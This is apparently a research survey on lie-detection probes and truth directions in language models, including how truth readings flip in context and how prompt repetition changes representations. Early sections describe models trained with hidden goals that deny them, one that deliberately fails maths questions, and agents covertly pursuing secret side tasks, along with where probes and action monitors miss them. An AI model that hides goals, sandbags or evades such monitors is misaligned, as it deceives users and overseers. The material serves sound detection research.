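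The researchers tested four kinds of probe, from ordinary linear ones to a small transformer that compares many tokens and layers. One test used agents that did an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a second one, with a question after every step about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environment, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The advantage was much larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. The researchers set the thresholds on the same data they used to report results, so all the detectors may look somewhat better than they would be in use.

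They also tested the eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied having various goals, one of which it did have. The small-transformer probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender. The lowest AUROC was 0.63, for a model that deliberately fails maths questions. The AUROC for that model rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, which suggests that without one the model may not represent itself as having the goal.

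These results are better than those Cooney and colleagues reported, but the improvement may come more from the question than from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also computed a much simpler score from the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" after the question. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so reading the internal state added nothing on average in this test. It did help in other tests, including with some of the smaller models that had changed an answer to match a hint.

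The appended question may also fail to distinguish honest mistakes from lies. Suppose an assistant says in good faith that the bank is closed, and a search result then shows that it is open. If the question comes after the search result, the model has already read the correction, so "Yes, I responded truthfully" may look false, and the contrast score could be the same as for a lie. Asking right after the claim, before the search result, would avoid this.

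None of these scores measures intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't aim to detect it, and define their target as statements the model believes to be false. Under that definition, a lie to cover up sabotage and a lie to spare someone's feelings get the same label, and a true statement chosen to mislead counts as honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* likewise argues that several probes presented by their developers as deception detectors are really trained to detect lies. The agents with secret tasks were told to pursue them, so catching those agents doesn't show that a probe would recognise a plan the model had formed on its own.

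A model's knowledge of its own goal can depend on the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. The model denied having this goal to both groups. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. They suggest that the version of the assistant that free users meet doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials as lies, but it still missed a hidden goal that the same model would pursue with business customers.

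## Why truth readings flip as a conversation continues

Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality readings reversed over a conversation. They asked each question afresh after a longer or shorter stretch of conversation, so each reading comes from a new vector, not a revised version of an earlier one. It is less clear what the differences between these vectors represent. The model may be playing a role, it may have something like a new belief, or the probe may be tracking the expected answer instead of the truth.

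### The margin score

They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. Because "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions and "No" to the other half, a probe that only detects the word "Yes" does no better than chance. Some questions are generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and their answers shouldn't depend on the conversation. Others concern the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

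For each question, they filled in "Yes" as the model's reply in one run and "No" in another, and saved the vector at that word. This lets them score both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have given. They fitted a factuality probe by logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. To summarise the results, they used a margin score:

margin = sum over questions q of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

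Here a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. An example with two questions and invented scores:

| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty prompt**, question 1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| **Empty prompt**, question 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **After a conversation**, question 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| **After a conversation**, question 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

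The margin falls from 7 to −4. In the last row, the probe classifies both answers as non-factual, but it still ranks the false answer above the true one. Lowering both scores equally does not change the margin, so a negative margin means the ranking has reversed.

### Opposite day

A short prompt was enough to reverse the ranking of factual and non-factual answers. In the prompt, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model complies and then answers two example questions, answering yes to whether the Earth is larger than the sun. The gap between factual and non-factual answers to new science questions shrank a lot after the announcement alone and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

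Gemma's own answers also changed, from 99.0% correct on the generic questions with an empty prompt to 11.8% on opposite day. Guessing would give about 50%, so scoring this low requires Gemma to still have information about the right answers.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model treats as correct to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled by what is actually true, and refitted the probe. Their main results on longer conversations use this more robust probe.

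### Consciousness, chakras and stories

The researchers tested it on two conversations that Gemma had not written, presenting the model's side of each as Gemma's own. One was a published exchange between a person and another model about whether that model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in the body, in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

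The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic fell below zero in both conversations. Gemma's accuracy shows a similar split:

| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
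| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The consciousness figures are based on counting denials of such experiences as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. The effect was at least as strong for the chakra questions, which are less ambiguous.

The reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could read factuality reliably, from about layer 24 up. It also appeared with CCS, a method that finds a direction without labels, though after a conversation CCS often failed on the generic questions too. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal in the opposite-day test, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty prompt, so the longer test had no reliable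 baseline.

Some conversations moved the readings back and forth. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. The researchers also extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The chakra margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The generic margin unexpectedly dropped, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

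Fiction changed the truth readings far less than the conversations did. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions about its content barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed the readings more.

### New vectors for new questions

A truth reading can flip without any change to an old vector, because a "Yes" after the first turn and a "Yes" after the last are at different positions, with different text before them. If the first question and its "Yes" stayed in the transcript as the conversation continued, the causal mask would keep the score at that "Yes" the same.

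In the argument between two copies, the score swings with each new turn even though the vectors for the earlier speeches stay the same. These flips are cases of re-encoding, often together with a changed answer.

In a follow-up test, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and got a similar reversal. They take this as support for a role-play explanation, since the reversal happens whether the model is talking or only mimicking a script. But a causal transformer computes the same vectors for a text whether it wrote the text or was given it, so the test shows that the reversal also happens with different wording and is weak evidence about role-play.

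### Role-play or a changed belief

The readings change quickly, which is the better evidence for role-play. If the consciousness conversation had given Gemma a lasting belief, that belief shouldn't change every time the speaker does. The weak effect of stories also fits role-play, because a story doesn't cast the model as someone who holds the views in it. Still, the same results could be described as beliefs that depend on context. Testing whether the apparent belief persists when challenged or supports further reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

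Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They wrote false statements that each character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and others on the same topics, also false, that the character would have rejected. They applied a truth probe at the end of each statement and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

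With only a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified as that character every time. The probe's scores for the character's false beliefs still stayed close to its scores for other false statements. They differed slightly in the expected direction for all 15 characters, but the difference was far too small to be a reversal.

They also trained models in three ways. One used 300 answers written in character. Another, Open Character Training, instils a character's voice and worldview more thoroughly. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. For the behavioural tests, they put a false claim in the model's mouth and then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama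 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims from the others. Its rise in truth score is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, the claims that moved most. Even so, the table shows that a model can speak fluently as a character while barely committing to that character's false beliefs. Models with only in-character training often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

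If playing Darwin hardly changes a truth probe's readings, role-play alone doesn't explain why playing a spiritual guide reverses them. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's message, while Lampinen's team read the model's own "Yes" or "No", but moving the statements to the model's side made no significant difference. A more likely reason for the different results is that the chakra conversation already contains the model's own claims about chakras, whereas a character prompt mostly gives an identity and an era. The models and probes also differ, so running both measurements on the same conversation would be a fairer comparison.

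### A probe that tracks the expected answer

The remaining explanation is that the probe never isolated truth. In the game with allies and rivals, a probe trained only on allies can't distinguish the true value from the expected answer, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the true value, so for any probe trained on allies:

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

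A truth reading well below chance therefore doesn't show that the truth has gone from the model.

The labels don't determine which of the two a probe will track. Two of Jayabahu's models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, but probes trained on allies still recovered the true value, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The opposite-day questions in the refitted Gemma probe are a remedy for aliasing, because they separate the true answer from the expected one. A linear probe can't get round this by detecting opposite day and reversing the expected answer, since that depends on a combination of the two features that no weighted sum can express. But other labels may still coincide with truth:

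| Context and question | True answer | Expected answer | What the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt: does sound travel through a vacuum? | No | No | No |
| Opposite day: the same question | No | Yes | No |
| Chakra conversation: do chakras have divine power? | No | Yes | Yes |

On opposite day, the character is pretending and knows the real answer, while the guide in the chakra conversation is apparently sincere. The refitted probe was trained on examples like those in the top two rows, where the first and last columns agree, so it could be tracking the character's beliefs. That would explain why the chakra questions reversed and the generic ones didn't, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. This is close to the role-play explanation, but adds that the training data never distinguished the character's beliefs from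 the truth. Neither set of experiments tests this explanation directly.

### Whether the truth is still readable

A probe fitted on labelled examples from the context where a flip occurs can test whether the model still represents the truth after the flip. Jayabahu's probes, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, passed this test, but they may have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the value by comparing two queue lengths. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and perfect from layer 24, whereas when the prompt stated the value, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe reads something the model has computed, although no model lied reliably in this version.

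Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied a simpler kind of lying. They asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" with a prompt that told them to be honest, a neutral prompt, or one that told them to deceive by answering incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B got 97% of plain statements right with the honest prompt and 10% with the deceptive one. Mistral-7B, however, still got 92% right with the deceptive prompt.

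Long and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the instructed answer from the last token before the reply. With the better of two probe types, accuracy peaked between 80% and 87% for all three prompts. They conclude that the factual information survives and that later layers turn it into a false answer. The first claim follows, because under the deceptive prompt the instructed answer is the opposite of the true one, so swapping the probe's labels makes it predict the truth. But they fitted a separate probe for each prompt, so the accuracies don't show whether one fixed direction would work for all three. They didn't test the second claim with patching or any other causal method.

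In the paper's sparse-autoencoder analysis, the features active under the honest and neutral prompts were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt changed them much more, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. A few features were active almost only when the model was told to be honest, and others almost only when it was told to lie. The "flip" in the title therefore refers to features that respond to the instruction, while the truth of the statement was still readable.

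A little geometry shows how a probe can flip without any loss of information. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the vectors at the factual and non-factual answers. For a linear probe with weights w, one question adds this much to the margin:

w·(h⁺ − h⁻) = ‖w‖ ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ cos θ

θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the line from the non-factual answer to the factual one. If that line turns 60 degrees away from the probe, the margin halves. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at 120 degrees it is minus half its original value, although the two vectors are as far apart as ever.

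*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this kind of turn in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, it compared the difference between true and false responses with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two differences were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted the model's existing knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In three of the four models, the angle for contradicting passages grew again in later layers.

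Context generally increased the distance between the true and false responses, so it did not make them harder to tell apart. The measurement also reflects the difference between supporting and rejecting a statement, because the prompts told the models which to do. The result supports the idea that context rotates the truth direction, but the changes were not full reversals like those in Gemma.

### Why earlier falsehoods affect later answers

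A model might track whether the text so far is truthful because this helps it predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In a set of 2,913 news articles with labelled events, about 2.1% of the events were marked as definitely not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as they would be if labels were independent.

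To see whether this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, they trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example would be "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading predicts the last token better. When there are very many possible attributes, the gain in bits approaches:

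H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The gain is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the gain was enough for a one-layer model to develop a direction separating true from false sequences. The model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches. The direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and around the same time the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false sequences.

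The simplest version of the model shows how the direction can arise. Attention adds the attribute stored for the subject and subtracts the one that actually appeared. If the two match, they largely cancel. If they don't, the leftover makes the vector longer. Normalisation then rescales the vector to a standard length, taken here to be 1. Suppose the part that favours the correct next attribute also has length 1. It keeps that length if nothing is left over, but a leftover of length 2 at right angles to it shrinks it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, which makes the next prediction less certain.

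Llama-3-8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts when completing factual sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false vectors at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

This explains why earlier falsehoods matter, but it only partly explains the flips in Gemma. A single signal that the text is unreliable should make the model less sure of everything, but after the chakra conversation it still got 95% of generic questions right. The false attributes in the small models were also random, so the best response was to lose confidence, whereas on opposite day the best response is to give the opposite answer. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth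 direction and don't claim that large models use it.

### Fixed probes as lie detectors

After the chakra conversation, the factuality probe would have tended to score Gemma's false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Testing the probe on generic questions in the same conversation wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the probe still worked on those. Hollinsworth and colleagues' method of appending "Did you respond truthfully?" may not avoid the problem either, since the model answers that question in the same context and possibly in the same role. As with the hidden goal that a model denied to free users, there may be no lie to detect while the model plays the guide, even though the user receives false information.

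Refitting the probe for each new context can make truth readings appear to flip. Jayabahu tested 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. For 14 of them, probes refitted on the ally conversations had truth AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations. A single probe fitted with the remaining wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same rival conversations. For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both were perfect on allies. Most of the apparent flips therefore came from changing the probe. Fixed probes can fail too. One that scored perfectly when a value was stated fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the value.

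Jayabahu recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts and reporting fixed and refitted probes side by side. The training requires labelled examples of deception, which are hard to get if nobody has observed the model lying.

Steering has the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where an edit can still affect the output. In an empty prompt, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, the push made "Yes" more likely, as it did in the empty prompt, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

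The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and looked at few concepts besides factuality. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The main readings come from a position where the answer is already in place, so they can't show that the vectors there influence what the model says. The steering test used a different position. The researchers also didn't trace the mechanism, so it is unknown which parts of the conversation the answer position draws on when a reading flips.

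## Giving the model the text a second time

In the long conversations, later text changed the truth readings only because each new question added tokens. Repeating a text adds tokens deliberately, so that each word appears again at a position that can attend to the whole first copy.

### What the second copy can see

Suppose a prompt consists of the three tokens "bank was steep", followed by the same three tokens again. The table shows which positions (left) can draw on which others (top), with subscripts for the two copies:

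| | bank₁ | was₁ | steep₁ | bank₂ | was₂ | steep₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bank₁** | ● | | | | | |
| **was₁** | ● | ● | | | | |
| **steep₁** | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| **bank₂** | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| **was₂** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| **steep₂** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The causal mask still applies, so everything above the diagonal is empty. The first three rows are the same as for a single copy, so adding the second copy doesn't change the vectors in the first. But bank₂ can attend to steep₁, so the model can represent the second "bank" as the side of a river. This re-encoding needs no access to the model's internals.

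*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) describes repetition as letting every prompt token attend to every other. The second copy of each word can attend to every word in the prompt, but bank₁ still can't attend to anything after it. The second copy's representations also differ from those a bidirectional model would compute. For example, bank₂ can draw on was₁ but not on was₂, and the model computed was₁ without "steep". A third copy would partly make up for this, because bank₃ can draw on was₂.

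### Better answers without reasoning

Leviathan and colleagues tested repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025. They sent each question either once or twice in a row and told the models not to reason before answering. Across 70 tests, ten per model, repetition did significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, only about seven tests would cross it, and repetition would do worse in some of those.

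The gains were large on two tasks that the researchers designed to show the effect. In one, NameIndex, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. With a single copy, the names come before the question, so the representation of the 25th name can't reflect that the question asks for it. In the second copy it can, which would let the last position look up that name. This explanation is consistent with the causal mask, but Leviathan and colleagues measured only the answers. A third copy often improved results on this task substantially more.

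A longer prompt also gives the model more positions to compute in, whatever the extra tokens are. To check whether length alone helped, the researchers added full stops after the question until the prompt was as long as the repeated one. Accuracy did not improve, although the full stops could attend to the whole question, so the words of the second copy mattered in these models.

Newer models may benefit from extra tokens even when those tokens are meaningless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, filler such as "1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems that it had to answer immediately. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. For a model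 like this, a gain from repetition doesn't show that the second copy's content helped unless filler of the same length helps less.

Repetition made little difference when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. It won 5 of 28 tests, lost 1 and tied 22. The researchers had expected this, because a model's reasoning often starts by restating parts of the question.

### Why options-first questions gain most

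Leviathan and colleagues tested multiple-choice benchmarks with the question first and with the answer options first. Repetition helped more when the options came first. In that order, the model processes an option such as "oxygen and nitrogen in air" before the question about mixtures and compounds, so the option's vectors can't reflect whether it is a good answer. The second copy of the option comes after the question, so its vectors can incorporate information from the question.

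Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a similar problem in reading comprehension, where the passage can come before or after the question and its options. They tested 21 causal models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Question, options, passage, with the options' vectors replaced by those from the first prompt | 60.5% |
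| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

When the options came first, the models did about as well as they did with no passage. They could still repeat the options word for word about 95% of the time. Giving the options again after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points lost. Replacing the old vectors in the middle and later layers recovered 6.0, which is good evidence that the context missing from those vectors caused part of the loss.

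Models without a causal mask should be much less sensitive to the order. Flan-T5, which reads the prompt with a bidirectional encoder, had a gap of 2.3 points, and the diffusion model Dream had almost none. BERT and its relatives also showed no gap, but this is weaker evidence because they seem to have scored near chance.

The mask alone doesn't explain some of the results. The loss was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and only 9.9 when it was option D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but the mask hides the passage from all four options equally. Distance, or a tendency to pick the last option, may also play a part. They also ran the passage-first prompt while blocking the options from attending to the passage. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for the options-first prompt, where the options can't attend to the passage either, so the block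 must have disrupted something else too.

When the options come before the passage, the causal mask keeps information about the passage out of the options' vectors. The last position can still attend to both, and a better model might match them there. But Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, still lost 11.8 points when the options came first, so size alone hasn't solved the problem. When it reasoned step by step, the gap shrank to 2.0 points.

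*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gave vision-language models an image twice, with the patches of the second copy in reverse order. The paper predicted that reversal would help Qwen3-VL, which processes images causally, but not Gemma-3, which processes them bidirectionally. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match images to captions, reversal raised Qwen3-VL's score from 0.403 to 0.410 and lowered Gemma-3's from 0.318 to 0.298. These differences are small, and a random order worked about as well as the original or reversed order, so the order of the second copy seems to matter little as long as the copy covers the whole image.

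### When only the question is repeated

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant benefit from repeating the question. They tested five models on three question-answering datasets, with the question appearing one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1 8B on one dataset, and it wasn't statistically significant.

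In their main setting, the passage came first, followed by the repeated question. The first copy of the question could already attend to the whole passage, and the passage did not appear again after the question. The extra copies therefore gave the model almost no new route for information, so the null result is compatible with Leviathan and colleagues' gains.

Their other settings are harder to explain this way. In one, the question came both before and after the passage, so the model could use it while processing the passage. This was no better than asking the question only at the end. On one dataset the models were already 90% to 99% accurate and had little room to improve, but on HotPotQA they were only 51% to 63% accurate, so seeing the question first evidently doesn't always help.

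Another setting had no passage, so repeating the question was almost the same as repeating the whole prompt. The 6-point gain comes from this setting, but the scores of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. The questions are short and factual, and by the last word the model has processed everything it needs to recall the answer. With 500 questions per dataset, Shaier and colleagues could also have missed a real gain of a point or two.

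Repetition therefore seems to help most when the prompt puts a passage before the information the model needs to interpret it. If that information already comes first, a second copy may add little.

### When the model does the repeating

A model that restates a question in its reasoning creates the same kind of second copy, but it can reword the question and omit irrelevant details. A correction also gives later tokens new text to attend to, but the withdrawn statement can still affect the model's predictions, as in Ding's experiments with corrected dates.

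*Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three open reasoning models began by restating the question in 71% to 86% of their answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One of them, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, was right 63.8% of the time when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't. The problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so this comparison alone doesn't show that restating helps.

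To test for a causal effect, Hao and colleagues took wrong solutions without a restatement and cut them off halfway. They let the model continue either directly or after an inserted phrase about needing to look back at the question. The table gives the share of these problems that the model then got right:

| Model | Continued directly | Continued after the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
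| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained to reason | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Both conditions used the same random seeds, so the phrase caused the difference for the two reasoning models. The phrase doesn't contain the question, so it can only have prompted the model to go back to the question. A phrase such as "let me check my work" might have produced some of the same benefit. In separate tests, reintroducing the question midway through the reasoning worked better in most settings than inserting generic thinking words.

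Another experiment trained models on worked solutions that either kept or left out an opening restatement. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K with the restatements and 90.8% without them. The Llama-based model did worse on the strictest scoring, with 78.2% with the restatements and 80.5% without them. Restating therefore helps some models but isn't a reliable improvement in itself.

Hao and colleagues also found that, in layers 7 to 18, the opening restatement received 14.5% of later tokens' attention in correct solutions, compared with 11.6% in wrong ones. Attention to the original question differed much less. This fits the idea that the model uses its own newer copy of the question, but wrong solutions may also be longer, which would spread attention over more tokens.

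### Repeating only part of the text

A full second copy doubles the number of keys and values the model has to store and quadruples the number of query-key comparisons. This hardly matters for short prompts, because a model can process all the prompt tokens in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition slowed responses only for Claude models with very long prompts. For long documents, the extra memory and computation are considerable.

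Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, reduce this cost by repeating only the tokens that were hardest to predict. They measure this by the negative log-likelihood of each token:

NLL(tᵢ) = −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that it gave 0.01 scores 4.6. The method appends the highest-scoring 15% of tokens to the prompt after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens". Computing the scores exactly would require an extra pass through the whole model, so a small network called a gate uses the vectors at an intermediate layer to predict which tokens would score highest. The language model's own weights stay fixed, but a gate has to be trained for each language model, whereas plain repetition needs no training.

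For Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

| Prompt | Token positions stored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 236 | 66.9% |
| Two copies | 471 | 68.5% |
| Two copies, with the first one's keys and values discarded afterwards | 236 | 64.4% |
| One copy plus the selected tokens | 280 | 68.3% |

PARTREP kept most of the gain while using 59.4% of the storage of full repetition and 79.0% of the computation needed to process the prompt. Full repetition gained only 1.6 points here. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 62.5% to 60.3% and that of Gemma 4 E4B from 74.0% to 72.9%, but raised that of Llama 3.2-3B by 0.7 points. Leviathan and colleagues' finding of no losses therefore doesn't hold for every small model.

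A list of isolated tokens is a poor substitute for a sentence, since "steep" on its own leaves out what is steep. In a test with Llama 3.2-3B, repeating single tokens gave 61.5%, repeating the whole words containing them gave 64.6%, and including one neighbouring word on each side gave 66.0%. Some local context therefore seems necessary for the model to make good use of the repeated part.

The third row of the table is the most informative about revision. Accuracy fell below the single-copy result when the first copy was deleted, even though the second copy contains every word and had access to the entire text. On GSM8K it was 76.6%, compared with 87.3% when both copies stayed available. The model apparently still uses the older vectors after computing newer ones, much as Ding found with garden-path sentences. Part of the drop could come from the deletion itself, since removing the start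 of a text may disturb a model for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### What changes in the vectors

Most of these results concern the model's answers rather than its internal representations. Repeating the text may improve answers because the second copy is better represented, because the model does extra computation, or because the relevant words are closer to the end. Showing that the second copy represents a word differently because of later text requires comparing the word's vectors in the two copies.

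In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison for text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector so that a search engine, for example, can find texts with similar meanings. A common way to get an embedding is to average the last-layer vectors of all the tokens. In a causal model, this exaggerates the similarity of texts that begin alike. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical vectors for the first three words, although the sentences express different attitudes.

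The echo embeddings method puts the text into a prompt twice, as in "Rewrite the sentence: …, rewritten sentence: …", and averages only over the second copy. To test whether the second copy reflects later text, its developers had GPT-4 write sets of three texts that began with the same words. Each set had an original, a version whose ending paraphrased the original's, and a version whose ending meant something different. They gave Mistral-7B each text twice in a row and averaged the second-copy vectors for the shared opening only.

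In the second copy, the opening's representation was usually closer to its representation in the text with the paraphrased ending than to the one in the text with the different ending. The opening words were the same, so the difference must have come from what followed them in the first copy. This comparison directly measures re-encoding in an ordinary causal model.

It is less clear what the difference represents. The last layer largely encodes a prediction of the next token, which the model can look up in the first copy when the text is repeated. At the end of the shared opening, the vector might therefore mainly encode the first word of the ending rather than a new interpretation of "She loves summer". Comparing middle-layer vectors, or leaving out the last token of the opening, would help distinguish these possibilities.

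On MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, echo embeddings outperformed ordinary ones by more than 9% without fine-tuning and by about 0.7% with it. An alternative is to use only the last token's vector, which can draw on the whole text. Springer and colleagues found that this worked well on their artificial examples until they added one random token to the end of each text. Averaging over the second copy still worked with the random token added.

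Duan, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training*, found that repeating the text improved whole-text embeddings from GPT-2 and Llama-2 models trained on Chinese. But plain repetition made results worse when they used the second occurrence of an ambiguous word to tell which sense it had. This may be because the last-layer vector in the second copy encodes more about the next word than about the current one, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

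Their own method, ReBA, combines the vectors of a word and of all the tokens after it, including those in the second copy. For a text of n tokens that appears twice, the new vector for token i is:

eᵢ = α′(i, i) vᵢ + α′(i, i+1) vᵢ₊₁ + … + α′(i, 2n) v₂ₙ

Each v is a last-layer vector, and α′(i, k) measures how strongly token k attended to token i. To get it, Duan and colleagues average each attention matrix with its mirror image, so that a later token's attention to an earlier one also counts in the other direction. They then take the highest value over all heads and layers. Suppose the text is just "bank steep", repeated once. The first "bank" can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. If the highest attention it receives from the next three tokens is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, averaging halves these weights, because the masked entries on the other side are zero:

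e₁ = v₁ + 0.2 v₂ + 0.3 v₃ + 0.1 v₄

This gives "bank" a vector that depends on "steep" without any training. Despite the name "backward attention", the calculation happens after the model has finished running. The new vector, e₁, is a better summary for someone else to use, but the model never uses it, and the original v₁ and the stored keys and values don't change.

GPT-2's last-token vector averaged 0.26 on a set of Chinese embedding tasks with one copy of the text, 0.29 with plain repetition and 0.36 with ReBA. Llama-2 scored 0.40, 0.47 and 0.48, so nearly all of the larger model's gain came from plain repetition. For word senses, ReBA clearly outperformed both a single copy and plain repetition.

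### A truth probe on both copies

No published study seems to compare readings along a truth direction on the first and second copies of the same text. Leviathan and colleagues list how token representations vary between repetitions as a question for future work, and the embedding studies measured similarity of meaning, not truth. It is therefore unknown whether repeating a claim together with its retraction would change a truth probe's reading of the claim.

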